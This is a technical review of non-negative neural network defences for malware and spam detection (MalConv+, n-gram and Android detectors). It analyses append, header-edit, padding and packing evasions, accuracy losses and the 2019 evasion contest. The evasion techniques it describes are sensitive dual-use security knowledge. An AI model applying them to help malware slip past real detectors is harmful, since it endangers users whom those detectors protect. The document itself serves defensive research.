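A file's length is rarely a multiple of 500, so its last window usually contains both file bytes and padding. A file of 600,130 bytes ends with a window of 130 file bytes and 370 padding symbols. The first 370 bytes an attacker appends replace this padding. If a channel's maximum came from this window, its pooled value may fall.

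The fully constrained network with a zero padding vector is also safe when appended bytes complete the last, partly filled window, because each byte replaces a zero vector with a non-negative one. A network with constraints only on the head is not safe in this case, even if it ignores windows that contain only padding. The case is realistic because the payload in Kreuk and colleagues' attack completes the last window before it fills a new one.

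### Edits to the header

Adding a new section to a file requires editing the header and the section table, whereas adding bytes at the very end does not. These edits replace bytes in the file's opening windows, so the score can rise or fall. Of the two forms of append attack, only adding bytes at the very end therefore comes close to the ideal case for the guarantee.

A defender can calculate how much such edits could matter. Let p̃ₖ be the largest output of channel k over the windows that the attacker leaves untouched. Whatever happens in the other windows, the new pooled value is at least p̃ₖ, so the new score is at least

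σ(Σ aₖp̃ₖ + b)

where b is the bias of the head. Take the same head as before and a file with three windows. The header window gives (0.9, 0.1) and two code windows give (0.8, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.7). The sum is 0.9 + 1.4 − 2.0 = +0.3. Without the header window it is 0.8 + 1.4 − 2.0 = +0.2, so no edit confined to the header window can hide this file. If the first code window gave (0.1, 0.3) instead, the sum without the header would be 0.2 + 1.4 − 2.0 = −0.4, and an edit to the header might be enough to evade detection.

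How well the guarantee holds in practice depends on which parts of a file the trained detector relies on. A detector that relies heavily on the header loses much of the guarantee when an attacker adds a section.

### Insertions must not shift the windows

MalConv's windows start at fixed positions, every 500 bytes. If an attacker inserts a single byte near the start of the file, every later byte moves by one place and the contents of every later window change. The max-pooling argument then no longer applies, because it requires the original windows to still be in the file.

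An insertion is safe if it starts at a window boundary and its length is a multiple of 500 bytes. The later windows then move but keep their contents, and max pooling doesn't depend on position. If an insertion of that length starts in the middle of a window, it splits that window in two and leaves the others intact.

Safe insertions are unlikely in Windows executables because compilers commonly round the size of each section on disk up to a multiple of 512 bytes. Inserting 512 bytes shifts the later content by 12 bytes relative to 500-byte windows. Insertions in 512-byte blocks restore the alignment only when they total a multiple of 64,000 bytes, the smallest common multiple of 500 and 512. Later versions of MalConv often use 512-byte windows. In the MalConv2 paper, Raff and colleagues explain that powers of two perform better because compilers align code to them. Windows of this size also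 make insertions of whole 512-byte blocks compatible with the guarantee.

A convolution that moved one byte at a time would not depend on alignment, since every stretch of 500 bytes would be a window. An insertion would break only the windows that cross the insertion point. But the network would compute 500 times as many windows.

Fleshman and colleagues write that their approach "should still work" if the attacker inserts content between functions instead of at the end of the file. The max-pooling argument doesn't support this, because such an insertion usually shifts later bytes relative to the window boundaries. It also changes the distances between functions, so many instructions that refer to other parts of the program must change.

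In a related attack, Kargarnovin and colleagues inserted unused code into a program's source and recompiled it. Almost all the resulting files evaded MalConv+. The researchers suspect that these files no longer contained many of the byte sequences the network detects. This explanation is plausible and doesn't depend on the embedding objection. Although the attack only adds to the source code, recompiling changes existing windows throughout the file, so the attack isn't purely additive in MalConv's input.

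### The length limit

Appending content to a file leaves the existing bytes in place, but inserting content earlier can push bytes at the end past MalConv's 2 MB limit. The network then no longer processes the windows containing those bytes, and the pooled values may fall. An attacker can also place the malicious payload beyond the limit from the start, so the network never processes it. Raff and colleagues call the non-negative defence "only moderately effective" for this reason.

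MalConv2 removes the limit by changing how it computes the maximum. Training the original network took 128 GB of graphics memory, mostly to store the output of every channel for every window. Max pooling uses only one of those outputs per channel. MalConv2 first processes the file in overlapping chunks and records only the position of the largest output for each channel. It then copies the stretches of bytes at those positions into a short sequence and runs the network on that sequence in the normal way. This reduced the memory to 1.1 GB and the time for one pass over the training data from 21.5 hours to 70 minutes.

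Reading the whole file made almost no difference to clean accuracy, which was 91.27% with the 2 MB limit and 91.14% without it on a newer version of the EMBER data. About 14% of those files were larger than 2 MB, and the largest was 271 MB. For a non-negative detector, reading the whole file is a clear improvement because it removes a way around the guarantee with little or no loss of accuracy.

The copying step could introduce a small error. When it places two distant stretches side by side, a window that crosses the join may produce a false maximum, a high output that doesn't occur in the real file. An attacker's additions could change which stretches are copied, remove the false maximum and so lower the score. Raff and colleagues say they never observed such false maxima. The error cannot occur when windows don't overlap, as in the original MalConv, because each copied stretch is then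 exactly one window. Pooling each chunk separately would prevent it in other designs.

### Whole-file gating in MalConv2

MalConv2 also has an optional component, global channel gating, that invalidates the max-pooling argument. It lets the contents of the whole file affect how the network treats each part. Raff and colleagues added it because the original network cannot combine evidence from distant parts of a file before pooling. They give the example of encryption functions, which are more suspicious in a program that also accesses the file system.

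The network has two branches. One reads the file and pools the result into a context vector g. The other computes a vector xₜ for each window t and multiplies it by a gate that depends on the context:

xₜ × σ(xₜ · tanh(Wᵀg))

where W is a table of learned weights. The second branch then applies max pooling to the gated vectors and passes the result to the head. The gate is a number between 0 and 1, so it can suppress a window but never amplify it.

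Appended bytes can change g, and g affects the gate of every window, including the old ones. The max-pooling argument's only requirement was that each window's output depend on that window alone, and this no longer holds. Suppose a single channel has W = −2 and an old window has x = 2. If g is 0, the gate is σ(0) = 0.5 and the output is 1.0. If appended content raises g to 1, the gate falls to σ(2 × tanh(−2)) ≈ 0.13 and the output to about 0.25. Unless another window makes up for the loss, the pooled value falls and a non-negative head passes the drop on to the score.

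Raff and colleagues show that gating works over long distances in practice. In one malicious file, the addresses of the attacker's control servers were more than 6,000 bytes from the functions for connecting to the internet. Adding the gate increased the number of channels with their maximum at the internet functions from 0 to 10, and reduced the number with their maximum at ordinary file-handling functions from 3 to 1. The gate helped detection in this case, but an attacker could try to add content that closes it on the malicious parts of a file.

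Further constraints would restore monotonicity. If the values in xₜ and g and the weights in W are all non-negative, and the branch that computes g is monotone, added windows can only raise g and open the gates further. The gate would range from 0.5 to 1, since the sigmoid of a non-negative number is at least 0.5. Such a network could still learn that encryption and file access together are more suspicious than either alone, because that rule involves no negation, but it could not learn to discount a suspicious window because of harmless content elsewhere.

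In Raff and colleagues' tests, which put no constraint on the weights, gating improved accuracy from 91.14% to 93.29%. But a defender who adopts the gated version as published loses the guarantee, even if the head has a single output and no negative weights.

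## The 2018 experiments: non-negative networks under attack

Two papers tested non-negative weights against evasion attacks in 2018. Fleshman and colleagues worked mainly with raw bytes, and Kouzemtchenko with yes-or-no features of Android apps. Both assumed a white-box attacker who adds content to a malicious program and removes nothing.

Fleshman and colleagues trained their malware detectors on 2,000,000 files and tested them on another 80,000. They built an ordinary and a non-negative version of each detector, and marked the non-negative one with a plus sign, as in MalConv+.

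### The gradient attack on MalConv and MalConv+

For the raw-byte detectors, they repeated the attack by Kreuk and colleagues on 1,000 randomly chosen malicious files, placing the payload in an unused section appended to each file.

Kreuk and colleagues had already confirmed that such files still work: the programs behaved identically before and after the attack. The payload was also hard to spot by its entropy, a measure of how random bytes look. Average entropy rose from 3.75 to 4.1, while compressed or encrypted code usually exceeds 6.

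Fleshman and colleagues varied the size of the appended section, because more space should let the attacker add more benign evidence. In the end, 95.4% of the files evaded MalConv and 0.6% evaded MalConv+. The 0.6% must count only files that MalConv+ detected before the attack, because MalConv+ misses about 11% of malware even without an attack. Under this attack, MalConv+ would still catch about 88% of all malware and MalConv less than 5%.

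An attacker who follows the gradient against MalConv+ can only make the payload's outputs smaller, and max pooling discards them once they fall below the outputs of the original windows.

### Why 4.6% of the files resisted on MalConv

The 4.6% of files that the attack could not get past MalConv all had a malware score of exactly 1.0 before the attack. Mathematically, the sigmoid function never reaches 1, but in the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, its result rounds to exactly 1 once its input, the sum z, exceeds about 17.

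This rounding disables the attack because the slope of the sigmoid is

σ′(z) = σ(z) × (1 − σ(z))

If σ(z) is exactly 1, the slope is 0. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so it normally works even when the gradient is tiny, but a zero gradient gives it no direction.

A determined attacker could therefore still have made these files evade detection. Fleshman and colleagues point out that the attacker could replace the sigmoid with a linear output while computing the payload. This would make the gradient usable again, and the payload would work just as well against the original network. The true evasion rate for MalConv is probably higher than 95.4%.

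### How padding let some files past MalConv+

Under the guarantee, no file should evade MalConv+, but 0.6% did, which would be about six small files in 1,000. Fleshman and colleagues examined these files and found that they still evaded detection when the appended section contained random bytes instead of computed ones, so the gradient search had contributed nothing.

They traced the problem to padding, which both networks had learned to treat as slight evidence of malware. In their account, this evidence was enough to make the networks classify the small files as malicious, and replacing some of the padding changed the classification back to benign. They proposed using the zero vector for the padding value.

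The random-byte test shows that the choice of bytes didn't matter, but it doesn't prove that lost padding was the cause. Header edits or changes to the last window could have had the same effect. Two tests could separate these causes. One would append bytes at the very end of the file, which requires no header edit, and the other would repeat the attack on a network retrained with the zero vector.

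### Byte n-grams and spam words

Fleshman and colleagues also tested a simpler detector, a logistic regression on 6-byte n-grams. They started with the million most frequent n-grams in the training files. A lasso penalty, which sets unhelpful weights to zero, left about 67,000 in use. To attack this detector, they appended n-grams to each malicious file one at a time, starting with those weighted most benign, until the verdict changed. Appending 41 n-grams, at most 246 bytes, was enough for every file to evade detection.

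N-Gram+, the non-negative version, was trained without the lasso penalty because the constraint already sets the benign weights to zero. No file evaded it, because the attack looks for negative weights and N-Gram+ has none. Appended bytes can displace padding in MalConv, but they can't displace anything in N-Gram+ because its features record only whether a sequence occurs in the file.

The same method reproduced the good-word attack on spam filters. Fleshman and colleagues trained logistic regression on two public email collections, one from 2006 with 37,822 messages and one from 2007 with 75,419. The features recorded which of the 10,000 most common words each message contained. The attacker could read the model's weights directly, whereas Lowd and Meek's spammers had to find good words by guessing or querying the filter. Adding very few words was enough to get every spam message past the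 filter.

| Detector | Added content | Evasion rate, ordinary version | Evasion rate, non-negative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Section with bytes chosen by gradient | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| 6-byte n-grams | 41 n-grams | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2006 emails | 7 words | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2007 emails | 4 words | 100% | 0% |

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge had earlier defended against good-word attacks with multiple-instance learning, which treats a message as a collection of parts and flags it if any part looks like spam. Under attack, their filter had a precision of 0.772 and a recall of 0.743 on the 2006 emails. Fleshman and colleagues' non-negative filter had a precision of 0.912 and a recall of 0.820, and adding good words could not reduce its recall. The non-negative filter did better despite facing a better-informed attacker, though differences in how the two groups prepared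 the emails could account for part of the gap.

Fleshman and colleagues also put non-negative weights in the final layers of image classifiers, with a separate sigmoid output for each class. The attacks they tried could no longer make the classifiers give a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing with high confidence, although low-confidence errors became easier to produce. They acknowledge in a revised version of the paper that stronger attacks, such as projected gradient descent, break this defence, and that it doesn't help when an attacker will accept any wrong answer.

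### Kouzemtchenko's experiments on Android apps

Kouzemtchenko started from an attack that Grosse, Papernot and colleagues had developed for Android in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016). They used DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 apps, 5,560 of them malicious. Each app has 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests access to the camera. Their main network has two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units each.

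The attacker may only add features to the app's manifest, the file in which an Android app declares its components and permissions. An extra line there doesn't interfere with the program. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Compute how the benign score would change with each feature.
2. Among the manifest features the app lacks, add the one that would raise the benign score most.
3. Repeat until the network calls the app benign or the attacker has added 20 features.

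With malware making up 30% of each training batch, 63.08% of previously detected malware evaded the network, after an average of about 14.5 additions.

Grosse and colleagues tried to stop the attack by training on fewer features, but this mostly made the network easier to fool. When they kept only manifest features, the evasion rate rose to up to 99%. Selecting features by where they come from or how common they are can leave many that an attacker can add to make malware look benign. Fleshman and colleagues describe non-negative training as another form of feature reduction, but it specifically removes the features that would lower the malware score.

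Kouzemtchenko rebuilt the network and tested several defences. In his results, the false negative rate is the share of malicious apps the network misses when nobody attacks it.

| Network | Evasion rate | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, Grosse and colleagues | 63.08% | 9.73% | 1.29% |
| Ordinary network, Kouzemtchenko | 96.7% | 6.29% | 0.21% |
| Non-negative weights throughout | 0% | 6.29% | 0.75% |
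| "Manifest-restricted" network | 0% | not given | not given |
| Penalty on negative weights | 18.86% | 11.15% | 1.71% |
| Distillation at temperature 100 | 3.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% |

His ordinary network made fewer errors than the original but was much easier to evade. He doesn't explain the difference, so his own ordinary network is the fairest baseline for his defences.

Non-negative weights stopped every attack and left the false negative rate unchanged, but they more than tripled the false positive rate. If these rates applied to all 123,453 benign apps in the collection, the number of false alarms would rise from about 260 to about 930. Kouzemtchenko plays down this increase when he concludes that the defence works "without significant loss of accuracy". The comparison is also slightly uneven, because he trained the non-negative network for 30 passes over the data and the ordinary one for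 10.

Kouzemtchenko doesn't describe the "manifest-restricted" network, but the name suggests that it constrains only the weights of manifest features. Such a network could still use benign evidence from an app's code. If the later layers were also non-negative, no addition to the manifest could lower the malware score, but an attacker could still lower it by adding code. Kouzemtchenko describes the remaining features as coming from runtime analysis, but Grosse and colleagues state that all the features are static. More than 300,000 of them are network addresses in the code, and an attacker can add an address without using it.

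### Soft penalties on negative weights

Kouzemtchenko hoped that discouraging negative weights, instead of forbidding them, would recover some accuracy. He tried two penalties for each weight w below zero:

N1(w) = |w| and N2(w) = w²

The best network from his search used only N1, with a strength of 0.67, and did worse than the fully constrained network on all three measures. N2 provided no meaningful protection, probably because its pull on a weight weakens as the weight approaches zero. At w = −0.01, the slope of N2 has a magnitude of only 0.02, compared with 1 for N1. Training under N2 can therefore leave many small negative weights, which an attacker can combine by adding several features.

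He also penalised the hidden units' values and the individual products of weights and inputs, in case later layers were amplifying small negative weights. Neither penalty improved the results much. Fully non-negative weights were therefore safer and more accurate than any compromise he reports.

### The same network on newer apps

Herzog and colleagues later tested the same architecture on Google Play apps. They trained it on apps from 2021 and updated it monthly, then evaluated it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Their white-box attacker could add up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps. Every attack on the ordinary network succeeded, and none succeeded when all layers had non-negative weights.

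They also tried constraining only the output layer, which corresponds to the looser condition in Fleshman and colleagues' paper. The evasion rate stayed at 100%.

Herzog and colleagues found a far greater loss in detection than Kouzemtchenko had. They measured it with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100 for a perfect detector. The score fell from 37.5 for the ordinary network to 13.1 for the non-negative one. The two studies used different apps, features and intervals between training and testing, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to any one of these differences. But the small loss on DREBIN doesn't carry over to every collection of apps.

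### Distillation and gradient masking

Distillation looked almost as effective as non-negative weights in Kouzemtchenko's main results. It trains a second network to match a first network's probabilities instead of the original labels. During training, both networks divide their outputs by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. Higher temperatures give less extreme probabilities.

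When the network is in use, the temperature goes back to 1. The outputs of a network trained at temperature 100 are then much larger than an ordinary network's, so its probabilities are extremely close to 0 or 1. The gradient almost disappears, for the same reason as on files with a MalConv score of 1.0. An attacker who relies on the gradient can't tell which features to add, even though adding them would still fool the network. Researchers call this gradient masking.

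Kouzemtchenko tested for it by attacking the ordinary network and giving the resulting apps to the distilled one. Only 3.4% of apps had evaded the distilled network in a direct attack, but it misclassified 95.3% of these, so distillation had hidden the weakness without removing it.

This result is a reason to be cautious about any defence supported only by a failed gradient attack. Non-negative weights on yes-or-no features have better support because there is a proof for them. That proof doesn't fully cover MalConv+, since the published network doesn't meet all of the proof's conditions. We can't infer from MalConv+'s low evasion rate under a gradient attack how often a different kind of search would evade it.

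### What the attack on MalConv+ left out

Fleshman and colleagues used an attack that Kreuk and colleagues had designed for a network that can learn benign evidence, which the non-negative network cannot do. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, would target the remaining weaknesses. It might displace as much padding as possible, choose bytes to complete the file's last partly filled window, or alter header fields that the network associates with malware. Random bytes did as well as computed ones on the files that evaded detection, which suggests that the experiment barely explored these possibilities. The 0.6% success rate applies only to this unsuitable attack, and a better one could succeed more often.

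The experiment also covered only one kind of addition, an unused section appended to the file. It did not cover the slack between sections, where Kreuk and colleagues had also placed their payload and where the guarantee doesn't apply. Fleshman and colleagues tested the size of the appended section thoroughly, but size was probably not the most important variable. In Kreuk and colleagues' tests, payloads of 1,000 to 2,500 bytes evaded detection about as often as those of 500 to 999 bytes, at rates between 98% and 99.2%.

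The threat model excluded several other attacks. Fleshman and colleagues did not test deliberate changes to the header, apart from those needed to add a section. They also did not test removing suspicious content or packing the program, which means compressing or encrypting it and adding a small routine that restores it when it runs. Packing replaces most of the bytes that a static detector uses to classify a program.

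Fleshman and colleagues defend the narrower threat model by arguing that malware has to keep working. Unlike a spammer, who can write almost anything, a malware author can't simply delete the code that does the damage. If adding content no longer helps, the attacker has to rewrite the program or hide its contents, for example by packing it. The researchers call forcing attackers to remove malicious content "the desired outcome" and suggest dynamic analysis to counter packing.

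The argument is convincing for removal. Replacing a suspicious function with a less obvious one takes an attacker much more work than appending a few hundred computed bytes. The argument is weaker for packing, because ready-made tools can pack a program automatically. Dynamic analysis is also slower than static detection, and malware can evade it.

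## Accuracy on unattacked files: the cost of ignoring benign evidence

Most files that a malware detector scans are harmless and haven't been altered to fool it. On these files, and on malware that its authors haven't padded, the non-negative constraint has no benefit and prevents the detector from using signs of legitimate origin. Fleshman and colleagues expected this to reduce accuracy, and it did for both of their malware detectors and both of their spam filters.

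### Why no threshold makes up for the loss

An ordinary detector can compare S − B with a threshold, where S is the amount of suspicious evidence in a file and B is the amount of benign evidence, while a non-negative detector can use only S. Suppose a backup program has S = 3 and B = 4, and a simple piece of malware has S = 2 and B = 0. A threshold of 1 on S − B separates them, since the differences are −1 and 2, but no threshold on S can. With a threshold above 3, the detector clears both files. At 2 or below it flags both, and in between it flags only the backup program.

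The defender must either miss the malicious file or flag the harmless one, unless another feature distinguishes them, as with the harmless installer described earlier. MalConv+ classifies each file using only 128 pooled values. If its guarantee holds, whenever it flags a malicious file it must also flag every harmless file whose 128 values are all at least as high.

Herzog and colleagues estimated how common this problem is among Android apps. It affected 32% of the malware with a list of 10,000 features and 14% with a list of 100,000. Their description is brief, but the figures appear to count malicious apps whose listed features all occur together in some harmless app. A monotone detector that uses only the listed features can't catch such malware without also flagging the harmless app.

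Malware can also lack suspicious evidence altogether. In the non-negative n-gram model, every file with none of the suspicious byte sequences gets the same score, σ(b), where b is the bias. An ordinary model could still rank these files by how much benign content they have.

### Measured losses

The table shows each detector's results before and after its designers or later researchers imposed the constraint.

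| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, Fleshman and colleagues | 94.1% → 89.4% | 91.3% → 90.8% | 97.2% → 88.8% |
| 6-byte n-grams, Fleshman and colleagues | 95.5% → 91.1% | 92.6% → 91.5% | 98.7% → 88.5% |
| Spam filter, 2006 emails | 96.5% → 82.6% | 97.4% → 91.2% | 99.3% → 82.0% |
| Spam filter, 2007 emails | 99.7% → 93.6% | 99.9% → 96.2% | 99.9% → 94.0% |
| MalConv, Kargarnovin and colleagues | 94.98% → 90.50% | 98.17% → 99.26% | 93.14% → 84.37% |

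The AUC, which is the share of pairs of malicious and harmless files that the detector ranks in the right order, fell from 98.1% to 95.3% for MalConv and from 99.6% to 95.5% for the n-gram model. The ordinary n-gram model was clearly better than MalConv, but the two constrained models have almost the same recall and AUC, so much of the n-gram model's lead must have come from benign evidence.

The ordinary MalConv was not a weak baseline, since its AUC is close to the 98.2% that Suciu and colleagues quote for the original.

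Kargarnovin and colleagues retrained both versions on their own collection of 58,157 Windows files. Accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.7 in the 2018 experiment, and recall fell by 8.8 points, compared with 8.4. A separate group found nearly the same losses on a much smaller dataset, so the original result is unlikely to have been an accident of the data.

Their collection may understate the problem, though. VirusTotal scans each file with many antivirus engines, and they kept malware only if at least 20 engines had flagged it and benign files only if no more than two had. This left out the ambiguous files, which are probably the hardest for a detector that ignores benign evidence. They also unpacked the installers they had downloaded and collected the programs inside, because they worried that a network would learn to recognise particular installers. Installers are a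 likely source of false alarms for a monotone detector, since they write files and change system settings much as malware does.

Fleshman and colleagues' image classifiers each lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 71.7%. The researchers first trained these networks without the constraint, then retrained them with non-negative weights in the final layers only. Training a non-negative network from scratch often gave worse results. The same procedure might reduce the accuracy loss for MalConv, where protection against added windows requires constraints only in the head, but they don't report trying it.

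### Errors per 10,000 files

Accuracy on these test sets is a poor guide to daily use because malware made up about half of the files or more. The published figures allow a conversion to other proportions. If R is the recall, P the precision and π the share of malware in the test set, the false positive rate is

πR(1 − P) / [P(1 − π)]

and the accuracy makes it possible to work out π. For Kargarnovin and colleagues' test, both versions of MalConv imply that about 58% of the files were malware. The false positive rate then comes to 2.4% for MalConv and 0.9% for MalConv+.

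A malware share of 10% is more realistic for some uses. It is roughly the share among the Google Play apps that Herzog and colleagues used, where two VirusTotal detections were enough to label an app malicious. The share on an ordinary office computer is probably far lower, so the table also gives results for 1%.

| Per 10,000 files | MalConv | MalConv+ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% malware: missed, of 1,000 | 69 | 156 |
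| 10% malware: false alarms, of 9,000 | 219 | 80 |
| 1% malware: missed, of 100 | 7 | 16 |
| 1% malware: false alarms, of 9,900 | 241 | 88 |

Which model is more accurate depends on the share of malware in the test set. On the test set's own mix, MalConv+ makes about 950 errors per 10,000 files and MalConv about 500. With 10% malware, MalConv+ makes 236 errors per 10,000 files and MalConv 288. The two make the same number of errors when malware makes up about 15% of the files. Making fewer errors below that share doesn't make MalConv+ the better choice there, because one missed infection can do more harm than many false alarms.

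Fleshman and colleagues' figures don't show the same benefit. The false positive rate works out to roughly 9–10% for both networks, though the entries in their table don't all imply exactly the same share of malware. In a set of 10,000 files with 10% malware, MalConv would miss 28 malicious files and MalConv+ would miss 112. Each would raise 800 to 900 false alarms.

### Very low false positive rates

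Neither network would be usable at a false positive rate of 9%, which means 9,000 false alarms for every 100,000 harmless files. A vendor would raise the threshold until the rate was perhaps 0.1% and accept the lower recall. Accuracy at the default threshold doesn't measure how much malware each network would still detect at the higher one, which is what matters in practice.

AUC barely reflects how much malware a detector catches when false alarms have to be rare. The part of the ROC curve with false positive rates below 0.1% covers only a thousandth of the graph's width, so it contributes at most 0.1 percentage points to the AUC. A detector could miss all malware in that range and still have an AUC of 99.9%. The ordinary network's higher AUC therefore doesn't prove that it detects more malware in that range, because the two networks' ROC curves could cross.

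Both groups plot ROC curves for their detectors, but neither reports a number for recall at a fixed, very low false positive rate. Kargarnovin and colleagues' test set, with only about 4,000 benign files, is too small to estimate it well. A false positive rate of 0.1% would correspond to about four files, so the estimate would depend on which four happened to score highest. Fleshman and colleagues tested on 80,000 files, about half of them benign, so the same rate would correspond to about 40 files, which is enough for a useful estimate.

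### Whether lost recall suits antivirus products

Fleshman and colleagues consider the trade-off "especially effective" because the loss in accuracy comes mainly from recall, and antivirus vendors already prefer to miss some malware rather than interfere with their customers' legitimate programs.

In Fleshman and colleagues' results, the constraint lowered recall by 8.4 points and precision slightly, so it did not reduce false alarms. Vendors accept lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, but an operator can make that trade with any detector by raising its threshold. The lower AUC also means the constrained network is worse overall at ranking malware above harmless files.

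Kargarnovin and colleagues' results fit the argument better, because their false positive rate fell by more than half. But raising the ordinary network's threshold might have achieved the same reduction with a smaller loss of recall. A fair test would set both networks to the same false positive rate and compare how much malware each detects.

The argument fails for the spam filters. Assuming about two thirds of the test messages were spam, as in the full collections, the share of legitimate messages blocked rose from about 5% to about 15% for the 2006 emails and from about 0.2% to 7% for the 2007 emails. Few email users would accept that. Recall also fell. Ordinary words seem to be more useful for recognising legitimate mail than benign bytes are for recognising legitimate programs.

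Fleshman and colleagues make a stronger case when they compare the loss with the damage from an attack. Under the gradient attack, recall falls to about 4.5% for MalConv but only to about 88.3% for MalConv+. If a share a of all malware uses the attack, the two networks detect equally many files when

0.972(1 − a) + 0.045a = 0.888(1 − a) + 0.883a

which gives a ≈ 0.09. MalConv+ therefore detects more as soon as about one malicious file in eleven carries an effective payload, with a similar false positive rate. This calculation assumes that attackers know the network's weights and that no better attack on MalConv+ exists. If attackers turn to methods that defeat both networks, the defender pays for the constraint and gains little from it.

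The researchers also anticipate the objection that commercial products are more accurate than any of their models, and reply that they lack an antivirus company's data and resources. That explains the low absolute figures, but leaves open whether better data would shrink or widen the gap between the two versions.

### Measurements on newer data

In the most recent of these measurements, Herzog and colleagues also constrained two Android detectors simpler than the neural network described earlier. The F1 score fell from 30.5 to 23.6 for a linear model and from 38.1 to 23.9 for gradient-boosted decision trees. Increasing the number of features from 10,000 to 100,000 raised the monotone trees' score to 28.2 but lowered the monotone linear model's to 20.4, so more features don't reliably make up for the lost benign evidence.

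Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, also describe a significant loss of detection in earlier work with monotonic models. Another defence, smoothing, combines a detector's verdicts on many partly blanked or shortened versions of a file. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports a loss of about 2% in both accuracy and AUC with this defence. That is roughly half MalConv+'s accuracy loss, although the tests used different data and the two defences protect against different changes.

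Kargarnovin and colleagues found that the constraint reduced the accuracy of their own detector, which uses function calls, by only about one point. None of these results measures how much accuracy a raw-byte detector would lose on recent Windows malware. Kargarnovin and colleagues' collection dates from 2022 or earlier, and Herzog and colleagues used named features of Android apps. Retraining MalConv and MalConv+ on EMBER2024 and comparing their recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% would measure this loss.

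### Running two models together

Fleshman and colleagues suggest a way to avoid most of the loss of accuracy. A defender could run an ordinary and a non-negative model side by side, use the ordinary model's predictions in normal conditions, and switch to the non-negative model's during an attack. To detect an attack, they propose monitoring the non-negative model's confidence, which they observed to be much lower during attacks.

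"Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks" gives figures for rejecting low-confidence answers only for image classifiers, not for malware detectors. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the non-negative network had an average confidence of 93.8% on ordinary test images, while attacks could not produce a chosen wrong answer with more than 30% confidence. Rejecting every answer with a confidence of 40% or less would have reduced accuracy by only 1.2%.

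The same signal makes little sense for a monotone malware detector. Adding content to a file cannot make the detector less confident that the file is malicious, unless the attack exploits a gap in the guarantee, such as lost padding.

An attacker could also avoid the trigger deliberately. Adding suspicious content raises the non-negative model's score and its confidence. If the attacker also adds enough benign content, the ordinary model may still classify the file as benign. Because the non-negative model's confidence is high, the system would stay in its normal mode and accept the ordinary model's classification.

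Herzog and colleagues give another reason to distrust this signal. They measured how well each detector's confidence separates its correct verdicts from its errors, using a score on which lower is better. The constraint worsened this score from 4.4 to 8.0 for the neural network, from 5.2 to 9.5 for the linear model and from 4.3 to 6.1 for the trees. A low malware score from a monotone detector can mean that a file is harmless or that it is malware with little visible evidence.

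Disagreement between the models is a better trigger. When an append attack makes the ordinary model clear a file, the non-negative model still flags it. An attacker who can only add content cannot lower the non-negative model's score to remove this disagreement. If the system uses the non-negative model's verdict in these cases and the ordinary model's verdict in all others, it flags a file whenever either model does.

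By Kargarnovin and colleagues' figures, if 10% of files are malware, the combined system would miss at most 69 malicious files per 10,000 files scanned in normal conditions. If every malicious file evaded the ordinary model, the combined system would miss about 156, the same as MalConv+ alone. But it would raise between 219 and 299 false alarms, depending on how much the two models' mistakes overlap. Harmless programs with suspicious traits cause the same disagreement between the models as padded malware does, so the system would flag them too. Combining the models recovers recall but adds false alarms, and Fleshman and colleagues say antivirus vendors prefer the opposite trade-off.

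Another option is to switch the whole system to the non-negative model when the two models disagree unusually often. This would keep false alarms at the ordinary model's level most of the time, but the first victims of an attack would have no protection, and an attacker who sends only a few files might never trigger the switch. An attacker could also force it by flooding the system with padded files. The system would then miss about 16% of unaltered malware instead of 7%, and the attacker could send malware that only the ordinary model would have caught.

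## A public contest: the 2019 static evasion competition

In August 2019 the security company Endgame launched a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference, in which anyone could attack a non-negative version of MalConv. Endgame organised it with MRG Effitas, which tests antivirus products, and VMRay, which makes sandboxes for analysing malware. The three announced it in *Endgame, MRG Effitas and VMRay Partner on Machine Learning Static Evasion Contest* (GlobeNewswire, 2019). Hyrum Anderson of Endgame, who co-authored EMBER, had proposed the idea to MRG Effitas the previous autumn.

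Contestants received 50 working malware samples from 21 families and had to alter them until three detectors classified them as benign. *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, which Endgame published before it joined Elastic, describes the detectors, all trained on EMBER's 2018 data. One was an ordinary MalConv, another was a non-negative MalConv with the same structure, and the third was a LightGBM model that used gradient-boosted decision trees on EMBER's hand-designed features. Contestants had the code and all the parameters, so they were white-box attackers who could test files on their own computers as often as they liked.

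An altered sample earned one point for each model it evaded, provided it still behaved like the original. The maximum score was 150. The organisers checked behaviour by running each altered sample in VMRay's sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does, and comparing its traces with the original's. Altered files could be up to 5 MB, more than twice what the published MalConv reads.

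### Results and scoring faults

About 70 people registered and 11 of them evaded at least one model, according to MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*. William Fleshman, first author of the paper that proposed non-negative MalConv, reached 150 points first, on 28 August. Another contestant reached the same score a few hours later.

CrowdStrike's *Hardening Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attack* attributes Fleshman's win to plain text that he appended to or inserted into the files. MRG Effitas also links him to sections copied from known benign files, and mentions that added sections stopped some samples from working. His win shows that someone who knew the defence well could evade this version of it, but neither account breaks his results down by kind of edit, so it is unclear which additions were responsible.

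Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Security*, also report evading all three models with every sample. Their research group's blog, SECRET (2020), lists them in second place, but Ceschin and Botacin (2021), in *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe the result as a tie for first.

The ranking is poor evidence of whose method worked best. For about three weeks the scoring system rejected valid files and accepted invalid ones, and some contestants learned days later that their full scores were errors. Jakub Debski, chief product officer of the antivirus company ESET, led for several days, but he lost points in a scoring reset and had no time to resubmit his files after another reset. ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world* lists his provisional score as 133 points.

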